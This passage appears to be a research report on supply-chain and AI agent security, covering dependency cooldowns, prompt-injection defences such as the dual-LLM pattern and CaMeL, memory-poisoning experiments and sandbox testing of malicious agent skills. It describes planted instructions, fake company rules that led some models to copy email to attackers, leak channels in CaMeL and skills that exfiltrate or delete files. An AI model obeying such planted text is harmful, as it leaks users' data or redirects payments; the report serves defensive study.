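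In most of these tools, users have to turn the setting on, but some update tools apply a delay by default. In July, GitHub announced in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) that Dependabot would wait three days by default. Snyk, a security company, holds back its automatic upgrades for 21 days and doesn't let users change this. The code editor VS Code delays automatic updates of its extensions by only two hours, which would have been barely long enough to avoid the chalk attack.

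Programmers can easily bypass a minimum age for updates by accident. A project's setting doesn't apply when a programmer installs a package by hand outside the project. An old version of a package manager may also ignore a setting it doesn't recognise, as pnpm did in an attack on the Nx build tools. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that npm and pnpm now stop with an error when they find an unrecognised setting.

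A version's age can also be misleading. For one type of package, Dependabot counts from when the author last changed the code, so a version written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check. An attacker could also try adding a malicious file to an old, trusted release. PyPI plans to prevent this by refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Adds 3-Day Dependabot Cooldown to Limit Poisoned Package Adoption* (2026).

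### Does waiting depend on someone else getting hacked?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson argues that people who wait to install updates use everyone else as unpaid and unwitting testers. Those who haven't set a cooldown install a malicious version and get hacked. The registry then removes it, so the people who waited are safe. Paterson thinks this is unfair and can't work as a rule for everyone, because if everyone waits, nobody is left to get hacked first.

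Whether he is right depends on how people discover attacks. Suppose everyone waits seven days before installing a new version of a package. If only a victim can raise the alarm, the first victims install the malicious version on the eighth day instead of the first, the alarm comes a few hours later, and the wait has achieved nothing. But if researchers can recognise the malicious version without using it in a real project, they have a week to do so before anyone is at risk.

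According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Woodruff replies that security companies, package maintainers and registry operators all have strong incentives to find an attack before it reaches users. Security companies compete to be first, and they download and scan new packages without waiting for victims. He also thinks it's unrealistic to expect everyone to wait, because some people always want the newest version. In the discussion of his essay, yossarian said that scanners regularly find and report malware on PyPI, and that PyPI then removes it.

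Maintainers can also report an attack without installing anything. In many attacks the whole release is unauthorised, so the real maintainer only has to notice a version they didn't publish.

This is a good answer to the strongest version of the objection, but it relies heavily on the scanners. yossarian admits that much of the malware on registries is unsophisticated, and that scanners may become less accurate as attackers improve. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* notes that scanners detect a malicious package only when they have rules for the signs it shows. None of these sources measures what share of attacks scanners found before there was a victim. Without that figure, it's hard to tell how much protection would remain if nearly everyone waited.

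Paterson would move the wait from the users to the registry. In his proposal, a new version goes into an upload queue, where scanners can examine it, anyone can see what has changed, and volunteers can try it. The registry also notifies the maintainers that a release is coming. The public can install it only after some days. Debian similarly holds most new versions for 2 to 10 days before they move from its "unstable" collection to "testing". An upload queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, and would make stolen credentials less useful, since the thief couldn't distribute anything immediately. It would also require registries to do more work. Paterson suggests they could charge companies for faster review.

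Another suggestion, in *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, is to release packages in stages, which would share the risk more fairly than leaving it to whoever hasn't changed their settings. Unlike CrowdStrike, which receives health reports from its sensors, a registry receives none from the machines that install its packages, and a thief's code is usually designed not to cause visible errors. A staged release of packages would therefore be better at finding faults than attacks. A reader in the same discussion described a review period in which only scanners could see the new version, so no group of users would have to take the risk first.

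### Urgent security fixes

Woodruff called cooldowns free, easy and incredibly effective. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) accepted only that they are easy. They aren't free, because a user who waits a week for every new version also waits a week for every repair. If the repair closes a security hole, attackers can learn from the published repair where the hole is, so users who haven't installed it are more exposed than before.

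Most tools exempt security fixes from the wait. Dependabot proposes them immediately and overrides the project's minimum release age in pnpm and Yarn so that the package manager doesn't block them. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the wait automatically when the version in use has a published security warning. Bundler users can set the wait to zero for a single installation.

If a tool exempted every version labelled as a security fix from the waiting period, an attacker could avoid the wait by adding the label. A maintainer has to approve GitHub's warnings, so a stolen publishing password may not be enough to get an exemption, but an attacker who controls the maintainer's whole account could approve the warning. In the discussion of Woodruff's essay, a developer of Renovate, another update tool, suggested that the update tool should propose the fix at once while the package manager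 continues to block it until someone explicitly allows it. A person then has to review the exception, which causes a short delay.

The exemption also works only when someone has published a warning. Maintainers sometimes fix a security hole without knowing it was one, or without announcing it, and the fix is then held back like any other update. A cooldown doesn't protect against accidental security holes in the new version either. Datadog's example is Spring4Shell, an accidental flaw in a popular Java framework. The flaw was in versions old enough to pass any waiting period.

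Delaying a routine update by three days is worthwhile because it avoids attacks that usually last hours. When attackers are already using a security hole, waiting is normally riskier than installing a fix that might be malicious. Even then, an organisation with many computers can install the fix on a few of them first and on the rest an hour later. CrowdStrike's pattern files were also urgent, but installing them on a few machines first would probably have revealed the July 2024 fault within minutes.

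## How can an AI agent read and remember text it does not trust?

A programmer can wait a week before using a new package, but an AI assistant that handles mail has to read each message to find out what it is about. It could first have a copy of itself read the message in a sandbox, as in the bank account example. Developers can also build the assistant so that hostile text can do little harm even when a model obeys it.

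This approach doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest with 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 leading models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at the lowest rate, about one attempt in 200 succeeds, and an attacker can send 200 emails for almost nothing.

### One model plans and another reads

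In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which splits the agent's work between two language models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools such as email and payments, but is never given untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An orchestrator, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, passes values between them.

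Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice:

1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and writes a plan: find the supplier's latest email, get the account number and the amount from it, and pay.
2. The orchestrator fetches the email and its PDF and gives them only to the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model reads them and returns an account number and an amount. The orchestrator stores these under the names ACCOUNT and AMOUNT.
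4. The privileged model asks the payment tool to send AMOUNT to ACCOUNT. It knows the names but never sees the values.
5. The orchestrator fills in the values and makes the payment.

If the PDF contains hidden text telling AI systems to forward the last ten invoices, the quarantined model may well try to do so. But it has no email tool, so the most it can do is return a wrong answer. If it returns the hidden instruction as the account number, the privileged model never reads it, and the payment tool receives a sentence instead of a number.

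The quarantined model is effectively in a permanent sandbox. This is confinement, like Janus's treatment of document viewers, rather than a trial run, because no judge uses the model's response to the email to decide whether the privileged model may read it too.

What an attacker can still do depends on what the quarantined model may return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that searches a folder for this month's invoices. It gives each file to a separate quarantined model, which may answer only yes or no. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could do the same with a fake invoice. The file can't affect how the assistant treats the others.

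An attacker can do more with free text. In another of their examples, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. Someone who plants text in the calendar can't change the recipient, because the plan already names the boss, but they can rewrite the message.

### How CaMeL tracks where values come from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a leading system built on this pattern. Its privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Any value the program computes from others inherits their tags.

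Before the program calls a tool, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, the values going into it and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call. A policy might stop the assistant from emailing private data to anyone who isn't among its permitted readers. Nikolaou and colleagues write a policy for payments as a logical rule:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

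AG means "at every point in every possible run", and a value is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source. So the assistant must never send money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source.

In the version of the supplier email with hidden text, CaMeL's program has no step for forwarding invoices, and nothing in the PDF can add one. In the version without hidden text, the quarantined model correctly reads the thief's account number and returns it. The number is valid, so without a payment policy CaMeL sends the money to the thief.

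With the policy, CaMeL blocks the payment because the account number came from an email. It would also block a genuine change of account, because the tags would be the same. After confirming the change by phone, the employee can type in the new number, which CaMeL treats as coming from the user.

A tag shows where a value came from but not whether it is true. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that disguised false data got past several defences that stop injected instructions, including the dual-LLM pattern used on its own. CaMeL let through 23.1% of these attacks with its normal checks and none with its strict ones.

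Untrusted text can also influence which part of a program runs. If the program pays urgent invoices today and all others on Friday, a thief can get an invoice paid today by marking it as urgent. This lets the thief choose between two steps that the privileged model already wrote, but not add another.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for an agent with a simulated office, Slack workspace, bank account and travel bookings. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. The attacker's text is in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. Testers count how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal and how many ordinary tasks it completes.

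Several groups ran CaMeL again in 2026. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) each present a new defence and compare it with CaMeL on all four parts of AgentDojo. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses the banking tasks, with two models and three runs of each task.

| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
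| *Kairos*: all of AgentDojo, policies on | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| *SecureClaw*: all of AgentDojo, adapted version of CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues: banking, policies off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 (69%) |
| Garby and colleagues: banking, policies on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 (38%) |

Undefended models do much better on the ordinary tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of them and GPT-4.1 completed 75.3%.

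In the banking test, separating the two models alone stopped nearly all the attacks. Turning on the policies stopped the rest but almost halved the number of completed tasks. The test understates the value of the policies because AgentDojo's standard attacks consist of injected instructions, which the separation already handles. The policies matter more against false data, such as the thief's account number.

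Some tasks fail because no strict policy could allow them. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, the account number has to come from that untrusted file. Other tasks fail because the privileged model has to write its program before anyone has seen the data. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by reading it. CaMeL's privileged model never receives the output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format to every tool's description.

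CaMeL hinders stronger models less. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested it on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the attack text in the AgentDojo test sometimes replaces information the agent needs. In one case the injection overwrites the bill that the user wants to pay, so the agent could not complete the task under any defence. Success on ordinary tasks without an attack is therefore a better measure of how much a defence impairs the agent's normal work.

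Some models can also now resist the test attacks on their own. On a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, GPT-5.5 obeyed none of the injected instructions, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the particular attacks in the test, and that stronger ones might still work. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show whether the design or the model stopped the attacks, and researchers have turned to proofs to establish what the design guarantees.

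### What the proofs of 2026 cover

These proofs usually try to establish noninterference, which means that what an outsider can observe doesn't depend on the user's secrets. For example, if two runs of the agent differ only in the user's bank balance, the outsider must see the same thing in both.

Garby and colleagues found two ways in which CaMeL falls short of this. One arises when a step doesn't run, because CaMeL updates a variable's tag only when a step changes the variable. Suppose a program marks the customer as rich, removes the mark if the balance is low, and then emails an outsider if the mark is still there. When the balance is high, the removal step doesn't run, so the mark keeps its public tag, CaMeL allows the email, and the outsider learns that the balance is high.

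The other leak comes from repeated attempts. If a program fails, CaMeL's privileged model writes a new one, but the system does not track tags in the loop that controls these attempts. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, such as whether a balance is above a certain amount. Many attempts could reveal the whole secret.

Both leaks can happen only if the program has a particular structure, and an outsider can't write CaMeL's programs directly. The leaks are gaps in CaMeL's guarantees, and Garby and colleagues don't claim to have used them to steal data from a working assistant.

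LLMbda is a small programming language for agents, designed to close such gaps. A proof checked with the proof assistant Lean shows that every LLMbda program satisfies a form of noninterference. The guarantee concerns probabilities because language models answer partly at random. It does not cover what an outsider could learn from whether a program finishes.

Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, tries its program on artificial tools and rewrites it until it works, then runs it with the real ones. The artificial tools return no text from outsiders, so an attacker can't influence the rewriting through an error message. This trial run tests the agent's own plan but not the incoming email, which the agent sees only afterwards.

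Randori can also endorse a value, which means treating it as trusted despite its source. The privileged model must specify any endorsement when it writes the program, before any outside text arrives. With one of the models tested, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with endorsement and 30 without it. Across three models, it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

Endorsement is safest when the value can be only one of a few options. If the quarantined model must assign an email to one of *n* categories, an attacker can influence at most log₂ *n* bits (two bits for four categories). Letting the model choose among four accounts already on file would limit the damage in the same way, whereas endorsing any account number it finds in an email would let the attacker receive the payment.

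Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. For example, an assistant that tells people when its user is free has to reveal something about the user's calendar. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and restrictions, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted text.

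Let Act(*r*) be what the attacker sends during run *r*, and Obs(*r*) what the attacker observes. Two runs with different secrets form a leak if

Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂)

The attacker does the same thing in both runs but sees different results, so it can tell the secrets apart. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent could also reveal the difference between those secrets, perhaps in response to a different message. An injected instruction to send the calendar passes this test when anyone could get the calendar by asking for a meeting. An instruction to add a password reset code fails because no honest request would make the reference agent send the code.

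Dongol used another proof assistant, Isabelle, to check small formal models of 25 agents. Without tags, the dual-LLM pattern can leak the user's private notes, because the quarantined model can copy them into its answer and the plan may then send that answer to the attacker. With CaMeL's tags, the agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but only because it also blocks the honest reply.

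Even the tagged version leaks if the plan uses the quarantined model's answer to choose between two messages. Suppose the plan sends "1" if the answer is yes and "0" if it is no. Neither message contains private data, so both pass the policy, but an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the private notes. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values with the conditions that led to them, which should prevent this leak, though Dongol leaves the proof to future work.

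The clearest positive result is that an agent can't leak secrets through an injected call if it gives up its sending tools before it first reads untrusted text and never gets them back. The proof assumes that each injected instruction is a single call and that the model doesn't use the secrets to decide when to obey. Under this restriction, the agent can't reply to anything it has read. The framework also covers only leaks, so it doesn't address attacks such as redirecting a payment without learning any secrets.

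CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks some rules before the agent does anything. It maps all the steps CaMeL's program could take and searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends the path back to the privileged model, which rewrites the program. This static inspection uses no tools, so it leaves nothing to undo. The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, which may make CaMeLoT reject some safe programs.

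### Passing text from one agent to another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. They planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

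The database agent and the orchestrating agent both treated the planted text as data. But the orchestrating agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats such messages as instructions from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

They fixed this by giving agents separate channels for trusted instructions and data, enforced by the interpreter. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The fix lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

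Long-term memory can cause the same problem within one agent. The agent may treat text as data when it first reads it, then later retrieve it as one of its own notes. Dongol's results assume that a new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted text, and an agent that recalls memories from earlier sessions breaks this assumption.

### Why a stored entry is more dangerous

When a conversation ends, an agent usually loses any hostile text it hasn't saved. A saved entry can affect every later task for which the agent recalls it, even if the attacker is gone and the user's request is ordinary. By then the model no longer sees the original text, such as an email, and the entry may look just like the agent's other notes.

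For example, the assistant might read the thief's email in March and save the new account number. In April an employee asks it to pay the supplier, and the assistant retrieves the saved number and pays the thief. Someone who looks only at the April conversation sees a normal payment to the account on file.

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) treats storing an instruction and acting on it as separate events. Each test run had four sessions, and the software wiped the conversation before each new one. In the first, the agent read a document containing a fake company rule to copy outgoing email to an outside address. The next two sessions covered other matters. In the last, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update.

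Leong ran this test on 29 models and model versions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Seven sent the sensitive material to the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, and another eleven did so less often. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't store the rule.

The same stored rule could look harmless or dangerous depending on the next request. When the user asked only for a draft, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each, but they almost never sent any email at all. When Leong supplied the text and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 20 and Haiku in 6 of 20.

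### How often memory attacks succeed

The best-known figures come from MINJA, a memory injection attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025. The attacker only asks questions of an agent that other people also use, and doesn't need direct access to its memory. The questions are worded so that the agent saves misleading reasoning and later retrieves it when answering someone else. Dong and colleagues reported that over 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and that about 70% of attacks then produced the result the attacker wanted.

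These tests favoured the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil et al., 2026) repeated the attack on agents that answer questions about health records. The attack succeeded much less often when the memory already contained legitimate records, probably because the planted records had to compete with them for retrieval.

Leong's figures have a similar limitation. His document store held only three documents, two of them malicious, and nearly every search returned all three. The test shows what models do after finding a planted rule, but not how often they would find one among thousands of company documents. The tools were also simulated, so he doesn't claim the rates would apply to real systems.

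### Checking a memory before relying on it

An agent can check a memory entry when saving it, when recalling it, or both. Most checks inspect only the entry. Comparing the decisions that different memories lead to is closer to a trial run.

| Check | How it works | Trial or inspection | What it would show about the supplier email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly or trust score | A program or model scores how suspicious the entry looks | Inspection | An ordinary business message |
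| Provenance tag | Software records where the entry came from | Inspection | The number came from an outside email |
| Consensus among memories | A model works out what it would do on the basis of each related memory and compares the results | Limited trial | The new entry leads to a different account from the older ones |
| Execution record | Software compares the entry with a log of what the agent's tools actually did | Inspection | The email arrived, but nobody phoned the supplier |

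The usefulness of a score depends on the judge. One of Leong's classifiers, trained on 48 examples, was right about all 12 examples in its final test but failed to flag the false company rule. Two small language models also missed it, while three leading models recognised it. Sunil and colleagues found that the threshold also matters, because the agent rejected every entry when it was too strict and accepted poisoned entries when it was too loose.

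When an agent recalls several related memories, A-MemGuard, a defence published in 2025, has the model reason from each of them separately. A memory that leads to a different decision from the others is suspect. The system also saves its past mistakes as separate lessons, which the agent consults before it acts. Its developers reported that it reduced attack success by more than 95%, with little harm to normal use.

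Because A-MemGuard checks the decision a memory leads to, it can catch an entry that looks harmless on its own. But it relies on most of the related memories being sound, so if an attacker plants several matching entries, they may outvote the genuine one. A legitimate change of bank account would also conflict with every older memory.

An execution log protects against false claims about the agent's own past, such as a note that someone has already approved a payment. Ordinary software has to keep the log, because a model that has read hostile text may misreport what happened. The log can prove that the agent paid an account last month, but not that the account belonged to the supplier.

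A fuller trial would use a copy of the agent, as in the bank account example, but give it several ordinary tasks with and without the new entry, so that the judge could compare the results. Leong's experiment works much like this. Some models leaked only when he asked them to send an email, so a trial without that task would have missed those leaks.

### Six defences against a planted rule

In a separate experiment, Leong compared six defences on nine open-weight models. He tested each model with no defence and with each of the six, both with and without an attack, and repeated every combination 40 times, for a total of 5,040 runs. He had chosen models that always stored the planted rule, so the experiment measured only whether a defence stopped them from acting on it.

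Five of the six defenses largely failed. Two of them filtered only the user's question, so they missed the hostile text, which was in a document that the agent retrieved later. Another two checked the retrieved documents, using a small classifier and a small language model, but let the false rule through.

The fifth defence, prompt hardening, added four security rules to the agent's standing instructions. They told the agent to send email only to addresses the user had given in the current session, and to check where recalled facts came from. Attacks still succeeded in 77.8% of runs. The planted document looked like a company rule, and seven of the nine models followed it despite the new rules. Telling a model to check a fact's source protects much less than having software enforce a tag.

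The sixth defence, which Leong calls Memory Sandbox, removed the tool for recalling memories. No attack succeeded on eight of the nine models. The ninth had been safe without any defence but leaked in all 40 runs with this one, because it searched the document store again and found the planted rule there. Leong couldn't reproduce this result after restarting the system, so he treats it as an illustration. But three other models, which he ran through Amazon's Bedrock service, also searched the documents and leaked in 32.5–97.5% of runs. So blocking recall isn't enough if the agent can still find the original hostile document.

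Memory Sandbox effectively quarantines memories forever rather than testing them, despite its name. The agent can still save entries and list their names, but it can't read what they contain. The supplier assistant could list an entry for a bank account number but couldn't read the number, so an employee would have to provide it for every payment. This blocks harmless memories as well as poisoned ones, so the agent loses most of the benefit of having a memory.

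A less drastic design would treat every recalled entry as untrusted text. The quarantined model would read the entry, which would keep the tag from its original source. The payment policy would then apply equally to an account number that the assistant saved in March and one that arrived this morning. None of the six defences worked this way, so the experiment doesn't show how well this design would perform.

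## Can a new skill be tried out on a decoy agent first?

An assistant can use a recalled memory while treating it as untrusted data, but a skill is useless unless the assistant follows its instructions. The owner therefore has to decide whether to trust a skill before the real agent loads it. One way to test the skill is to give it first to a decoy agent, which is a copy of the agent in a sandbox with made-up files, passwords and keys.

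### Why reading a skill is not enough

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installing a skill only means copying its folder of instructions and scripts to where the agent looks for skills. From then on, the agent follows those instructions with all the access to files, networks and passwords it already had.

A skill's instructions do nothing until an agent interprets them, and the harm may come from a combination of parts that look innocent separately. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, found a skill for editing presentations that tells the agent to run a backup script on each finished file. The instruction sounds like a sensible precaution, and the script uploads a file to a server, as many harmless scripts do, but together they send every presentation the user edits to a stranger.

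Harmless skills also need sensitive operations. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found that half could run operating system commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could access passwords or keys. Only 5.4% were judged malicious or suspicious. A scanner that flags sensitive operations will therefore flag many harmless skills. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested Cisco's Skill Scanner, a static inspection tool, on 80 malicious skills and 60 benign ones. It caught 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the benign ones. With its optional language model turned on, it caught 85% of the malicious skills and flagged 40 of the benign ones.

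The skill author's description is not much help in judging what a skill can do. A skill can list the tools it uses, but in at least one major agent this list only lets the agent use those tools without asking the user, and doesn't block any others. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 770 skills had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. A skill can also write new instructions while it runs, so the agent may end up following different files from the ones a scanner read.

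### How SkillDetonate follows data through an agent

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts malware detonation to skills. Its tool, SkillDetonate, puts an unmodified coding agent in a container, a lightweight sandbox that shares the host computer's kernel. SkillDetonate records the system calls while the agent uses the skill. The verdict depends on these calls, not on the agent's account of what it did.

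System calls alone don't always show where data goes, because data can pass through the language model. If the agent reads a password file and later makes a web request that includes the password, the operating system records the read and the request, but nothing that connects them.

SkillDetonate makes the connection by marking the data:

1. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file outside the skill's own folder, SkillDetonate returns a unique label, such as "#data7", instead of the contents. Nobody reads the real secret.
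2. If the agent later writes "#data7" anywhere, that text must have come from the sensitive file, because the agent could not have learned the label any other way.
3. If a program reads marked data, SkillDetonate marks every file that the program writes afterwards. The mark stays even if the program compresses or encrypts the data.
4. If marked data goes to an outside address that isn't on an approved list, SkillDetonate reports a violation.

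A second rule covers damage and unwanted software. The skill may write only to approved folders, and SkillDetonate reports any program that the skill installs or runs from an untrusted source. If the skill creates a new instruction file during the trial, SkillDetonate gives that file to the agent to follow in the same session.

Ji and colleagues compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with a "naive agent", the same agent simply asked whether a skill is malicious. They used 150 malicious skills from SkillJect, which contains synthetic attacks, and 622 real ones from *MalSkillBench* (2026), which contains both malicious and benign skills. They tested each skill in its original form and in two disguised forms that did the same harm.

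| Detector | SkillJect attacks caught: original | SkillJect attacks caught: disguised | Real attacks caught: original | Real attacks caught: disguised | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 64% | 5% and 24% | 99% | 10% and 10% | 11% |
| Naive agent | 55% | 52% and 79% | 84% | 79% and 57% | 14% |
| SkillDetonate | 98% | 97% and 95% | 88% | 84% and 91% | 2% |

The static scanner did better than SkillDetonate on real, undisguised skills, but it failed on nearly all the disguised ones, while SkillDetonate's results hardly changed. The 2% false-positive rate is less certain than the detection rates. It represents three false alarms in 150 tests, which used 50 benign skills in three forms each, and Ji and colleagues didn't report a rate for benign marketplace skills.

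The markers mainly prevent false alarms. When Ji and colleagues removed them, SkillDetonate caught almost as many SkillJect attacks but flagged 16% of benign skills, because it could no longer distinguish reading a sensitive file from stealing it. When the researchers stopped feeding new instruction files back to the agent, detection fell from 95% to 30% for skills that unpack their real instructions during the run.

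In most of the cases that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. A cautious agent is therefore a poor decoy, since it reveals less about a skill than a gullible one would. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent for these tests to follow every instruction it reads. SkillDetonate also missed skills that needed a server that had gone offline or an account that the sandbox didn't have, and a few that ran past the 15-minute limit.

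### Running the same task with and without the skill

SkillDetonate can show that marked data left the sandbox while the agent was using a skill, but not what the agent would have done without the skill. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests this by treating the trial as a controlled experiment.

Suppose the accounts department wants a skill that copies figures from PDF invoices into a spreadsheet. SkillSentry would test it as follows:

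1. A language model reads the skill's description and lists what the task requires, such as reading the chosen invoices and writing one spreadsheet. Li and colleagues call this list the capability contract. The skill can't extend it by asking for more permissions.
2. The model reads the instructions and scripts, looking for anything that might go beyond the contract. If a script seems to search for saved passwords, the model plans a test for that. A reviewer, which is also a language model, rejects any test that has no basis in the skill's files.
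3. SkillSentry builds two environments. The ordinary one contains only what the task needs. The other, called the honey world, also contains the decoy that the test requires, such as a fake password file.
4. The agent does the same task four times, with and without the skill in each environment.
5. SkillSentry discards every effect that also occurred without the skill and checks the rest against the contract.

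The comparison is easy to write in symbols. Let E(*w*, 1) be the set of effects that the agent completes in environment *w* with the skill, and E(*w*, 0) the set without it. Each effect includes the action, its target and its result. The skill's contribution in each environment is then

D(ordinary) = E(ordinary, 1) \ E(ordinary, 0)

D(honey) = E(honey, 1) \ E(honey, 0)

The backslash removes everything that is also in the second set. An effect in D(honey) but not in D(ordinary) occurs only when the decoy is present. SkillSentry classifies the skill as unsafe if any remaining effect lies outside the contract and can be traced to the skill's files.

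### Why touching a decoy proves little

Decoy credentials are fake passwords or keys that no honest task requires, so they work well for detecting human intruders. AI agents, however, often open files they don't need. An agent asked to find this month's invoices may open every file in the folder, including the fake password file, with or without the skill. If the judge based its verdict on contact with the decoy alone, it would wrongly attribute the agent's own habit to the skill.

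Pandey and colleagues ran a control alongside some of their trials. In every control, the agent used operating system commands and read the settings where programs often keep their keys, so the researchers could learn nothing about a skill from seeing the agent do these things with it installed.

SkillSentry's comparison gives evidence of whether a skill caused a change in the agent's behavior, because all four runs use the same task, model and budget. The two runs in each pair also start from the same files, and the only planned difference between them is the skill. A language model may still act differently by chance in two identical runs, so SkillSentry replays suspicious actions to see whether they happen again.

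Causing an effect isn't necessarily wrong either. A backup skill makes the agent read files it would otherwise have left alone, but reading them is the skill's job. This is why SkillSentry also needs the contract.

In one of Li and colleagues' cases, the text of a skill for preparing briefings included a promise to delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter, a scanner that uses a language model to read skills, accepted the promise. SkillSentry put decoy files in the clean-up folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The files disappeared only when the skill was installed, and a second test gave the same result. This showed that the skill deleted files without permission, but not whether its author was malicious or had forgotten to write the confirmation check.

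Li and colleagues tested several scanners on MalSkillBench and on SkillTrustBench, another mixture of harmful and clean skills.

| Scanner | SkillTrustBench: harmful skills caught | SkillTrustBench: clean skills flagged | MalSkillBench: harmful skills caught | MalSkillBench: clean skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 97% | 54% | 96% | 39% |
| Skill Vetter, run in the OpenClaw agent | 98% | 49% | 99% | 4% |
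| SkillSentry | 96% | 4% | 95% | 2% |

All three caught nearly every harmful skill, but SkillSentry produced far fewer false alarms on SkillTrustBench. On MalSkillBench, having a model read the skill worked about as well as running it. Running the skill helped much more when Li and colleagues disguised the attacks in four ways. Skill Vetter then caught at most 22% of them, while SkillSentry caught between 76% and 100%. SkillSentry also made more mistakes on these tests, flagging 18% of clean skills in one of them.

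SkillSentry relies on reading a skill as well as running it. When Li and colleagues removed the reading stage, it caught only 8% of harmful skills on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench, because ordinary tasks seldom met the conditions for the harmful behaviour. A trial without prior reading can still work, though, as SkillDetonate caught 88% of the real MalSkillBench attacks that it ran. Truong-Le and colleagues also found that reading and running work best together. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A language model that read the skill scored 0.70. Adding evidence from a sandbox raised the score to 0.85, and adding static scan results raised it further to 0.89.

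The no-skill runs reduced false alarms too. Without them, SkillSentry's average false-alarm rate on the two benchmarks rose from 3% to 10%. It rose to 34% when SkillSentry stopped checking that a suspicious action had been completed.

The results also depend on which language models write the tests and judge the traces. SkillSentry's average score was 94% when one model did both jobs and 74% when two different models split them. Li and colleagues think this is because the two models interpret the contract differently. A company that replaced one of the models would therefore need to test the whole system again.

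### When the result is inconclusive

A trial may end before the suspicious part of a skill has run, because the agent refuses an instruction, never reaches it or runs out of time. The record can then look like that of a harmless skill. SkillSentry calls such a test "unresolved" and reports "no verified violation" only if every required test was completed. Zhao and colleagues also record these outcomes as inconclusive, and don't count a skill as benign just because they failed to reproduce the harm.

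*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) shows how much a sandbox trial can understate the risk of a skill. In its 5,629 completed runs of coding agents with malicious skills, monitoring confirmed that the harmful command ran only once. The trial had a two-minute limit and a restrictive sandbox, so the agent typically announced that it would run the command and was then cut off before finishing. The paper therefore reports "no evidence observed" for the other runs, and counts the agent's decision to comply as the security failure.

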